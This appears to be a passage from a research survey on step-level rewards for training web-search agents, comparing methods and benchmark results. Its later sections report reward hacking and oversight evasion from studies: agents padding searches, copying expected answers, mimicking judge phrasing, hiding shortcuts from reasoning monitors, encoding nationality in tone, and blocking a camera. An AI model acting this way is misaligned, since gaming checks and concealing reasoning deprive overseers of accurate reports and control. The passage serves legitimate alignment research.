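STAMP, from July 2026, creates each training question together with a graph of the hidden entities the agent has to identify and the relations between them. The agent must cite web pages in its final response. After the rollout, GPT-5.1 checks whether a cited page supports each hidden entity and relation.

Every supported entity or relation is worth 0.03. If several cited pages support it, they split the credit equally. STAMP then gives each page's share to the step where the page's address first appeared. This is usually the search that listed the page, not the later step that opened it. The team chose this rule because they consider writing a good query the main difficulty.

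A step's total credit $c$ can't exceed 0.10, and it changes the rollout's advantage $A$ as follows:

$$A_t = A\,\big(1 + \text{sign}(A)\,c\big)$$

If the final response in the invented rollout cites the page about Curious, and that page supports two hidden entities and the relation between them, step 3 gets a credit of 0.09. With a rollout advantage of −0.5, that step's advantage becomes −0.455. In a successful rollout with an advantage of 1.5, it would become 1.635. The empty search gets no credit, so its advantage stays equal to the rollout's in both cases. The same is true of a search that found a good page the agent never cited.

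These corrections are small, yet the results depend heavily on the exact limit. The table shows accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Limit on credit per step | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 |
| 0.05 | 17.9 | 29.1 | 71.0 |
| 0.10 (STAMP) | 20.9 | 36.3 | 73.0 |
| 0.15 | 16.3 | 27.7 | 65.0 |

Changing advantages by up to 5% lowered two of the three scores, up to 10% raised all three, and up to 15% lowered all three. This pattern is hard to explain by the size of the change. It seems more likely that training runs differ by several points by chance. If so, STAMP's gain over GRPO could be partly luck.

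The main ablations have the same weakness. Crediting every step in which the agent encountered a supporting page, not just the first, lowered the BrowseComp-ZH score from 36.3 to 31.1. Replacing the judge with a search for matching names and keywords lowered it to 26.6, below GRPO's score. The judge seems reliable, since a manual check of 200 rollouts found it correct on 96% of entities and 97% of relations.

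### EG-GRPO uses facts left over from writing the question

Developers often create hard search questions by following a chain of facts and then disguising the names. *EG-GRPO* points out that they usually keep only the question and answer. It also keeps the facts, as a checklist.

In one example, the agent must find the academic journal that published a certain writer's research on African literature. The clues to the writer's identity involve a concert tour and a film about a US president. The checklist has seven facts, including that the tour ended in 2012, the film *Lincoln* came out in 2012, and Ken Walibora published in *Research in African Literatures*. For each fact, the first step that finds support for it earns 1/7.

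EG-GRPO passes later credit back with a discount of 0.95 per step, so a search 20 steps before a discovery still gets 36% of the discovery's value. A necessary search that found nothing therefore gets much more of the later credit than it would under ABSeeker's discount, but a useless search at the same point gets just as much.

The share of facts a rollout finds does track its progress. In a sample of 320 training questions, the median correct rollout found 42% of the facts and the median wrong one 26%. But 42% is still less than half of what a question supposedly requires. The model may have recalled some of the missing facts from memory, and others may not have been necessary.

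The main ablation varies the weight of the step credit. With the 4B model, GAIA accuracy was 34.7% without step credit, 45.9% at the chosen weight of 0.5 and 37.2% at a weight of 1. The drop at a weight of 1 is possibly because too much emphasis on collecting evidence interferes with answering the question.

Another ablation tests EG-GRPO's rule of comparing a step with others that started from the same known facts. The full method, which compares more widely when few steps match, averages 32.3 across the five benchmarks. The average falls to 31.6 when the method always compares all steps for a question, and to 30.1 when it compares only exact matches. GRPO averages 27.3, so most of the gain over it doesn't depend on matching steps by their known facts.

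The judge that matches facts to pages has been tested on only 67 facts from ten rollouts. It agreed with people 91% of the time on whether the agent had found support for a fact.

KnowGPO, also from October 2026, is similar but doesn't need recorded facts, because a language model writes the list from the question, the answer and a successful rollout. Chen and colleagues score a step only by the new facts it finds itself, and compare it with other steps that started from the same known facts. A necessary search that finds no new facts therefore gets a negative step advantage whenever another search that started from the same known facts found some.

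### Scoring entities by their distance from the answer

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, from May 2026, uses a graph of entities with the answer marked. An entity $v$ that is $d(v)$ links from the answer is worth $2^{-d(v)}$. For the question "In which city was the director of the movie *Inception* born?", London is worth 1, Christopher Nolan 1/2 and *Inception* 1/4. "Science fiction" is related to the film but does not lead to the answer.

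A step earns this value twice, first when its search results mention an entity for the first time and later when the agent's reasoning first uses it. The second reward is for noticing what a search has found. The method normalizes the scores within each rollout, limits them to between −1 and 1, and calls the result $g_t$. The advantage is

$$A_t = A + 0.5\,|A|\,g_t$$

If a successful rollout has an advantage of 1.5, each of its steps can therefore receive between 0.75 and 2.25. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.5, the range is −0.75 to −0.25. A search that finds nothing usually has the lowest score in its rollout, so it is rewarded less after a success and penalized more after a failure.

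Distance from the answer distinguishes correct rollouts from wrong ones. After four steps, correct rollouts had come within 0.5 links of the answer on average, and wrong ones within 2.6. But the formula gives early clues the least weight. An entity five links away is worth only 1/32, even though the agent may need it to continue. Still, valuing all entities equally lowered the 8B agent's scores on three of the four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged.

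In the main ablation, the 8B agent scored 22.2% on BrowseComp-ZH with both rewards, 16.6% without the reward for finding entities, and 17.0% without the reward for using them. Both reduced versions did worse than GRPO, which scored 19.7%, so either the two rewards only work together or the scores are very noisy. The graph also has to be accurate, since deleting 10% of its entities lowered the score to 19.4% and removed the whole gain over GRPO.

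### SSPO compares the agent with a better-informed copy of itself

In SSPO, from August 2026, Wu and colleagues give a copy of the agent's model extra information and check whether this makes each of the agent's steps more or less likely. SSPO doesn't use a judge to score steps.

The extra information consists of the agent's wrong answer and a few pieces of evidence, 5.2 per question on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 collects this evidence from the web before training, so the method still depends on an outside model. If $P_T$ is the probability of a complete step under the informed copy and $P_S$ its probability under the agent, the weight of a step in a rollout with a negative advantage is

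$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{P_S}{P_T},\ 1.2\right)$$

SSPO multiplies the step's advantage by this weight only in rollouts with wrong answers. Suppose the rollout's advantage is −0.5. If the evidence makes a step twice as likely, its advantage becomes −0.25. If the evidence makes it half as likely, the ratio would be 2, but the limit reduces it to 1.2 and the advantage becomes −0.6.

In practice, the weight is probably close to zero or at its upper limit most of the time, because the probability of a step is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a step of 100 tokens, if each token becomes 5% more likely, the whole step becomes about 130 times as likely and its penalty almost vanishes. If each token becomes 5% less likely, the weight reaches its upper limit.

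Training the agent to imitate the informed copy would be simpler, but the copy rarely needs to search. On 50 training questions, the model averaged 17.7 steps without the evidence and 3.5 with it. The main ablation measures the effect of imitation on a sample of BrowseComp questions after 50 updates.

| Training | Accuracy | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.8 | 36.1 |
| Imitating the informed copy | 11.8 | 30.9 |
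| Separate weight for each token | 11.8 | 35.5 |
| One weight per step (SSPO) | 14.5 | 37.5 |

SSPO scored 12.4 without the collected evidence, so the wrong answer alone doesn't help. The extra pass through the model takes about 5% of the training time.

SSPO scores a query before its results come back, which can protect a sensible search that happens to find nothing. But the informed copy has information about where the evidence points, so it may assign a low probability to a search that rules out a wrong candidate and increase the penalty on that search.

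In *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judgments were wrong. They trained a 2-billion-parameter agent on questions with images, using a larger model as its teacher. In 43.7% of searches, the teacher's preference for or against a query didn't match whether the results made the correct answer more likely. In 19.8%, the teacher disfavored a query that found useful evidence. Their teacher had no extra evidence, so SSPO's informed copy may judge better, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare its weights with the search results.

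### Learning when every rollout fails

STAMP, the graph method and SSPO all multiply the final-answer advantage, so they give no step credit in tied groups. Wu and colleagues replace tied groups with extra copies of mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates, but the agent learns nothing from the hardest questions.

ABSeeker, EG-GRPO and KnowGPO add or substitute a separate step score, so the agent can learn even from groups in which every attempt fails. It isn't clear how much this matters. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on shorter searches, step credit in tied groups helped less than step credit in other groups. Neither *ABSeeker* nor *EG-GRPO* includes a similar test.

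FALCA, which had ties in 66% of groups during training, no longer compares rollouts with one another. Each token's advantage is a weighted sum of three rewards: one for a correct answer, one for the part of the search in which the agent solved a sub-question, and one from a judge that rates each step from harmful to critical. None can be negative. A harmful step gets 0 from the judge and a neutral one gets 1/3, so even a neutral step in a failed rollout becomes more likely. The agent can still learn to prefer good steps because training raises their probability more.

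With a 4B model, these advantages raised the average over five benchmarks from 61.2 with GRPO-style advantages to 64.7. The agent also searched more and used 30% more tokens, which may explain part of the gain. Removing a second agent that tries to refute the first one's candidate answers had a larger effect, lowering the average to 52.8.

### How much accuracy improves

The next table compares each step-credit method with GRPO trained only on final answers. Figures are percentages of correct answers, with GRPO's score before each arrow and the step-credit method's score after it.

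| Method | Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSeeker | 4B | 33.5 → 37.3 | 36.3 → 39.1 | 77.7 → 81.6 |
| STAMP | 30B | 18.9 → 20.9 | 30.8 → 36.3 | – |
| EG-GRPO | 4B | 6.7 → 8.0 | 16.7 → 23.5 | 34.8 → 45.9 |
| EG-GRPO | 30B | 10.3 → 11.1 | 22.4 → 26.1 | 42.7 → 49.1 |
| KnowGPO | 8B | – | 32.9 → 38.8 | 35.0 → 40.2 |
| Graph distance | 8B | 4.3 → 4.9 | 19.7 → 22.2 | 51.5 → 52.4 |
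| Graph distance | 30B | 14.9 → 42.8 | 33.2 → 45.7 | 62.1 → 70.9 |
| SSPO | 8B | 13.6 → 15.7 | – | 47.3 → 49.3 |

Every comparison favors step credit, but the 30B graph agent's 28-point gain on BrowseComp is unusually large because its GRPO baseline performed badly on long texts. Both agents had trained with at most 64,000 tokens of text, while the table shows their scores with 128,000. At 64,000 tokens, GRPO scored 34.2% and the graph method 37.3%, so about 3 points is the fairer estimate of the gain under training conditions. Handling longer texts better would be a real advantage, but this comparison uses a single run of each method.

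The other gains on BrowseComp range from 0.6 to 3.8 points. The smallest could easily be chance, because a score of 8% on 1,266 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions alone. On GAIA, a single question changes the score by about a point.

*EG-GRPO* also independently tests STAMP. With the same 30B base model that the STAMP team used, STAMP improved on GRPO by 0.5 points on BrowseComp and 1.7 on BrowseComp-ZH, compared with the 2.0 and 5.5 that the STAMP team reported. The two experiments used different training questions and judges, but the smaller gains fit the suspicion that the original ones were partly luck. GiGPO did worse than GRPO on average with the 4B model and only slightly better with the 30B model.

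Other choices matter far more than step credit. Three of the papers trained the same base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with GRPO, but they used different search tools and fine-tuned it on different numbers of example rollouts. The model scored 10.3% on BrowseComp with about 1,000 rollouts, 18.9% with about 1,500, and 34.2% (at 64,000 tokens) with about 10,000. Lu and colleagues raised ABSeeker's score from 37.3% to 55.3% without further training by letting the agent clear its context and continue when the text became too long.

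### What large open search models reward

According to Lu and colleagues, training for most existing long-search agents treats every step of a successful rollout as good and every step of a failed one as bad. Their examples include Tongyi DeepResearch, REDSearcher and OpenSeeker, three open agents with about 30 billion parameters each. They describe MindDR, from the car maker Li Auto, as an exception that gives credit to steps that find intermediate entities.

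A whole-rollout reward can measure more than the final answer. The STAMP team tested two such rewards on its 30B model. One rewards the share of hidden entities the agent identified, and the other combines the correctness of the answer with a score for its citations. Averaged over all questions in the three benchmarks, the model scored 24.1% with GRPO and a simple reward for correct answers, 23.6% with the citation reward and 20.9% with the entity reward. Adding STAMP's step credit raised all three scores, by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

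Whole-rollout rewards can also discourage specific behaviors. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a research agent that works with images as well as text, penalizes repeated searches even when the answer is correct. It penalizes idling and looping only when the rollout fails, so that a successful agent can stop early or keep researching. Each penalty lowers the reward for the whole rollout, not just for the steps that caused it.

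DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, writes long reports with citations. Such reports have no single correct answer, so its reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good report. The rubrics change during training to reflect what the agent's searches find. They are applied to the finished report, so the reward is again for the whole rollout. The backward methods would be hard to apply here because they need a verified answer to start from. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* lists this as a limitation of its graph, which can't score a step unless the question has a definite answer.

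## How step rewards can distort or be exploited by the agent

A step reward measures something that usually goes along with a correct answer, such as a relevant query or a passage about the right person. Training increases whatever the reward measures, whether or not the answers improve. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each component added to a reward also gives the agent something new to exploit.

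Step rewards can go wrong in three ways. The agent can exploit a flaw in how the program calculates the score. The score can be calculated correctly but measure the wrong thing, so the agent keeps collecting evidence when it should answer. A score that depends on the agent's written reasoning can change what the agent writes without changing what it does.

### A reward model that taught agents to search less

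In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score individual searches. In their example, an agent had to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. It searched for the father, found Jean Bretagne Charles de La Trémoille, and then gave that name as its answer. Training that rewards only the final answer would penalize the good search along with the mistake.

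DeepSeek-R1 generated the training data for the Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) by attempting questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, then labelling every search in its own rollouts. A search counts as necessary if it brings real progress, and as high-quality if the query is clear and relevant. The label is 1 if the search passes both tests and 0 otherwise. The TRM, which has 3 billion parameters, learned to predict this label from 10,000 labelled rollouts. Human annotators checked the labels on 100 rollouts and found 89% of them correct for each test.

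Before using TRM in training, Ma and colleagues used its scores for the searches and the answer to pick the best of five rollouts by a Search-R1 agent. On HotpotQA, the selected rollout was correct for 32.9% of questions, compared with 24.5% for a single rollout and 25.3% for a majority vote. At least one of the five was correct for 37.5% of questions, so the scores usually identified a correct rollout when there was one.

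When GRPO turns search scores into advantages by normalizing all the scores in a group together, it can discourage the agent from running later searches. Later searches tend to score lower, because an agent that has misread one result writes a worse query next. Most of them therefore fall below the group mean and get a negative advantage, which the agent can avoid by not running them.

Suppose four rollouts each run a first search, and two of the three with the best first search run a second.

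| Search | Score | Normalized in one pool | Normalized by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in three rollouts | 0.9 | +0.81 | +0.50 |
| First, in the fourth rollout | 0.7 | −0.16 | −1.50 |
| Second, better query | 0.6 | −0.65 | +0.71 |
| Second, worse query | 0.4 | −1.61 | −0.71 |

With one pool, a rollout that stops after a good first search totals +0.81. Continuing with the better second query lowers the total to +0.16.

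The remedy is to compare each search only with searches at the same position in other rollouts. The rollout with the better second query then totals +1.21 and the one with the worse query totals −0.21. They average +0.50, the same as the rollout that stopped, so continuing no longer lowers the average total by itself.

Agents trained with one pool averaged 2.36 searches per question, and agents trained with the remedy averaged 2.72. (The paper labels both as PPO agents, probably by mistake, since PPO doesn't normalize within groups.) The gap was widest on the single-hop sets, where running fewer searches isn't necessarily a fault. Accuracy is better evidence of harm. In a separate comparison, average exact match was 41.2 with one pool and 42.5 with the remedy, while final-answer training of the 3B model scored 42.3. Pooling therefore did worse than using no step reward, and the remedy roughly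 made up the loss.

The flaw here was in the comparison, and TRM's scores may have been accurate. The normalization in IGPO can penalize extra searches in a similar way.

The main GRPO results use the remedy, while the main PPO results come from adding each score to the last token of its search. The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets.

| Agent | Final answer only | With TRM |
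|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 32.8 | 34.9 |
| 3B, GRPO | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 37.9 | 40.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 46.9 | 48.6 |

TRM raised scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points in all four cases, with one score per setting. It also added 1.5 to 2.2 points for agents that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code. Each training update took about 9% longer. Switching from PPO to GRPO made a much larger difference than adding TRM, although GRPO also used five rollouts per question and PPO only one.

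Ma and colleagues tried other reward signals in the same 3B PPO setup, where final-answer training scored 32.8. AgentPRM, which labels a search by whether it can eventually lead to a correct answer, scored 31.9, and StepSearch's reward scored 30.7. A reward model that learned to score whole rollouts did worst, at 29.9.

### Gaming judges and citation rewards

There is little direct evidence that search agents learn to fool judge models. StepSearch's collapse came from a reward for query wording, which didn't use a judge. Wang and colleagues didn't check CW-GRPO's judge on agents trained with it. PiCA's reward model stayed accurate after agents were trained with it.

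The clearest measurements come from work outside search. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that look for defects in software repositories. One agent's judge score rose because it had started using the judge's phrasing in its reports, but its precision in identifying defects didn't change. Another agent found the file with the expected answers and copied from it. The cheating was discovered because the agent passed a test case that was impossible to pass without cheating.

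The same paper shows that testing a judge on the data used to tune it can overstate its accuracy. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories that the researchers used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

A search agent rewarded for its citations could exploit the reward by citing everything it retrieved, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls citation hacking. In that paper, the agent cites documents for its claims, and a judge scores how completely those documents cover the steps to the answer, so citing everything could earn full marks. To prevent this, the judge also assigns a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations. The penalty is a precaution, so it isn't evidence that agents would learn to cite everything.

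*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives its citation reward only when the final answer is correct, so an agent can't earn it by attaching impressive citations to a wrong answer. The reward is the share of criteria that the agent satisfies with cited evidence, as judged by a language model. On four benchmarks for long searches, agents trained with this method consistently did better than agents trained using GRPO with only a final-answer reward.

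That paper mainly criticizes final-answer rewards, which give full credit for a correct answer even if the agent took a shortcut or made up its evidence. Removing step rewards therefore doesn't remove the problem, because an agent trained only on final answers can still exploit that score, for example by guessing from memory.

### When another search pays better than answering

Even when a score is accurate, the agent can learn the wrong behavior from it, as the bicycle agent did when it rode in circles to collect rewards for progress.

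Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this in search. They trained a 3B agent with a reward for the quality of its queries, but not for whether each search was necessary. The agent averaged 3.96 searches per question, and at least 3.93 on every question set, single-hop or multi-hop. Training allowed five rounds, so if one round is used to answer, the agent was making nearly every search available. Its average exact match was 31.1, below the 32.8 for final-answer training. When the reward covered both quality and necessity, the agent averaged 2.75 searches and scored 34.9.

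The searches in this experiment earned little reward. With the paper's usual weight of 0.05, four perfect queries earn 0.2, while a correct answer earns 1. A small bonus is enough to distort the agent's behavior because the agent can collect it first and still answer later.

Suppose that, for the Curious question, each search a judge considers useful earns 0.1. After two searches, the agent has found Britney Spears and McComb, and it has a 90% chance of being right if it answers now. It could also look up the location of McComb, then its population, then Spears's early career. A lenient judge accepts all of these searches because they are on topic and return new facts. Each extra search lowers the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points because it makes the text longer and more confusing.

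After $n$ searches (two or more), the expected reward is

$$0.9 - 0.02\,(n-2) + 0.1\,n$$

Each extra search adds 0.1 to the reward but lowers the expected reward from the final answer by 0.02, so the agent maximizes its expected total by searching for as long as it can. After ten searches, the expected total is 1.74 instead of 1.10, but the chance of a correct answer has dropped from 90% to 74%.

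Extra searches sometimes reduce accuracy. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) made untrained Qwen2.5 models run a fixed number of searches on each question. On Natural Questions, the 14B model did about as well with one search as with more. On Bamboogle, its accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. The 7B model peaked at two, while the 3B model kept improving across the range tested.

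### How caps, costs and shaping change the sum

The table shows the expected reward for the same agent under different rules.

| Reward | 2 searches | 3 searches | 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 per useful search | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.74 |
| Same, total bonus capped at 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Same, with a cost of 0.05 per search | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
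| Same, with a cost of 0.1 per search | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 per useful search, correct answers only | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| 0.2 × share of useful searches, correct answers only | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Shaping, with the bonuses repaid at the end | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

A cap works here because the agent has already earned the full bonus by the time it finds the answer. But the right cap depends on how many searches a question needs. A cap of 0.2 gives no step reward for the third and fourth hops of a four-hop question, while a cap of 0.4 would reward two unnecessary searches in this example. StepSearch avoids having to choose a cap by rewarding the share of gold evidence found, which can't exceed 1 in total on any question.

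To solve the problem, a search penalty must exceed the bonus minus the harm that the search does to the answer, here 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. A penalty of 0.05 only slows the problem down. But a high penalty also applies to searches that were worth trying but found nothing. Under MT-PPO's rising penalty, even a useful search earns no net reward if it is the agent's fourth.

AutoSearch penalizes only searches the agent no longer needed. The agent writes a trial answer after every search, and the program finds the first search $t_c$ after which the answer matches the reference. Each search up to and including $t_c$ gets a reward of about $0.4/t_c - 0.05$, and each later one normally gets a penalty of 0.1. The total reward for the searches up to $t_c$ is therefore about $0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$, which is 0.30 if the agent could answer after two searches and 0.20 if it needed four. In the Curious rollout,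 the extra search on McComb's location would get the 0.1 penalty.

With a 7B model, AutoSearch averaged 48.0 exact match on six question sets with 1.27 searches per question, while the best Search-R1 agent in the comparison averaged 46.8 with 2.36 searches. AutoSearch also rewards better trial answers and valid format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search penalty. The rule also has a small flaw. If no trial answer is correct, every search earns 0.025. This is meant to encourage exploration, but it also rewards the agent for continuing to search when the corpus doesn't contain the answer.

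Giving the bonus only for correct answers doesn't solve the problem if the bonus still grows with the number of searches. The agent in the table would still get a higher reward for ten searches than for two. Rewarding the share of searches that are useful, as HiPRAG does, or the share of criteria satisfied, as *Chaining the Evidence* does, helps because it limits the size of the bonus. The judge still needs to be accurate. If it wrongly accepts extra searches, an agent that already has the full bonus can keep running them without losing reward, unless they make its answer worse.

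Shaping with a final potential of zero removes the incentive. The agent earns 0.1 for each useful search, then loses the whole sum when it answers. If the designer leaves out this deduction, the result in the table's second row recurs.

Giving a good step reward too much weight can also undo its benefit. In Ma and colleagues' PPO experiments with the 3B model, average exact match was 34.9 with a weight of 0.05 and 34.1 with 0.1, but fell to 30.6 with 0.3. That was about 2 points below final-answer training, even though the reward still required every search to be necessary. IGPO also had poor results even though its reward formula worked as designed. Its agent searched repeatedly and was penalized for valid answers that were missing from the dataset.

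### Pressure on written reasoning

Some judges, such as those in SLATE and CW-GRPO, score the agent's reasoning as well as its searches. Training makes highly rated wording more likely, whether the agent reasoned better or only described the same behaviour in a way the judge prefers.

Suppose the agent can recall that Spears comes from McComb and searches to confirm it. Before searching, it could write "I think the answer is McComb, so I'll confirm it" or "The passage gives no birthplace, so I need to search", and the query would be the same. A judge that accepts only claims supported by retrieved text might score the second version higher. If so, after enough training the agent would always write the second version, and a person reading the rollout could no longer tell when it was relying on memory. Whether search agents learn to do this is an open question.

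Google saw a similar effect in another kind of training, which did not involve search agents. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

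*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, so the model wasn't taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

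If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that left no trace in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Most shortcuts still left a trace, but someone monitoring the reasoning would have missed about four times as many as at the start.

Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why. The effect might be weaker with a search judge that rewards accurate reasoning than with a penalty on admitting to shortcuts, but the mechanism is the same because both make the reward depend on the text of the reasoning.

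A reward can improve an agent's reasoning without scoring the reasoning text. ECA bases its score only on the retrieved documents but also applies it to the reasoning before the query, so reasoning that leads to a good search becomes more likely, regardless of how the agent words it.

### The safety case for supervising steps

Some safety researchers think that training should rely more on the steps and less on results. Ought, an organization that worked on automating literature reviews, makes this argument in *The spectrum* (2022). It distinguishes process-based systems, in which people can understand and directly supervise each part, from outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts everything to improve the final result.

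An outcome-based question-answering system learns end to end to map questions to answers. A process-based system uses separate models to write queries, extract relevant passages and summarize them, and each model learns from human examples or feedback on its own task. Ought places WebGPT, an early search agent from OpenAI, between the two because it learned to write whichever queries led to highly rated answers.

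Ought gives two reasons for training a system on its process rather than its results. First, some important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, produce no results to train on for years, but people can already judge whether the reasoning is sound. Second, a system that optimizes a measured result will eventually find unwanted ways to raise the measurement, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The system has less incentive to do this if people have approved each step for good reasons.

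Ought also acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure. This is how it replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. The mixed results of step rewards in search fit this pattern, since researchers judge the agents by their final answers, which the simpler reward optimizes directly.

### How MONA limits long-range strategies

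In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned part of this idea into a training method. They focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour by combining two or more steps that would each be insufficient alone. A person who checks one step at a time may see nothing wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes that credit. The agent learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

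$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model rewarded valid and correct tests but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced how the model had written them. The model learned to write simple tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the model earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

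A search agent could find a similar strategy. If it writes its own list of sub-questions and a judge later scores its searches against that list, it would earn more reward by choosing easy sub-questions. These experiments did not test this risk, so it remains hypothetical.

Another experiment shows how reasoning can become misleading. A model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

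The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it made better decisions than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the applicant had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

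Unlike in the Google run, the monitor wasn't the main cause. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The reward for the final decision gave it the incentive to pass the information on. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be honest.

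### What the protection costs

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after an action. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model continue from each rewritten application, and they based the approval on whether the copy succeeded. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy.

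Most step rewards for search, including those in IGPO, TIPS and ReasonRAG, depend on what happens after a query, so they don't offer this protection. SLATE comes closest, because its judge scores a query before the search runs and the query gets no credit for later steps.

SLATE also illustrates the drawback, since its agent can't learn which of two equally rated queries finds the right town. In general, MONA's agents won't learn strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts first took for a mistake. Training on human experts' approval would probably never have taught AlphaGo to play that move.

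Shortening the horizon over which actions get credit for later rewards can prevent an exploit while still letting the agent learn the task. In a small grid world, an agent had to push a box into a hole, and could double its reward by first blocking the camera that watched the hole. It learned to block the camera only when training gave its actions enough credit for later rewards. When the approval used to reward its steps was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but some horizons still let it do so without learning to block the camera. ABSeeker's steep discount also limits the credit an action gets for later rewards, but its step scores still depend on what the searches find.

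MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected output. Similarly, a search agent could word a single query or citation to get a high score from the judge. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and consider it most valuable when results are hard to evaluate. Answers to short factual questions are easy to check against a reference, so a search agent trained with MONA on such questions gives up accuracy for protection it may not need. MONA could be more worthwhile for agents that write long reports, where the final reward is itself a judge's assessment.
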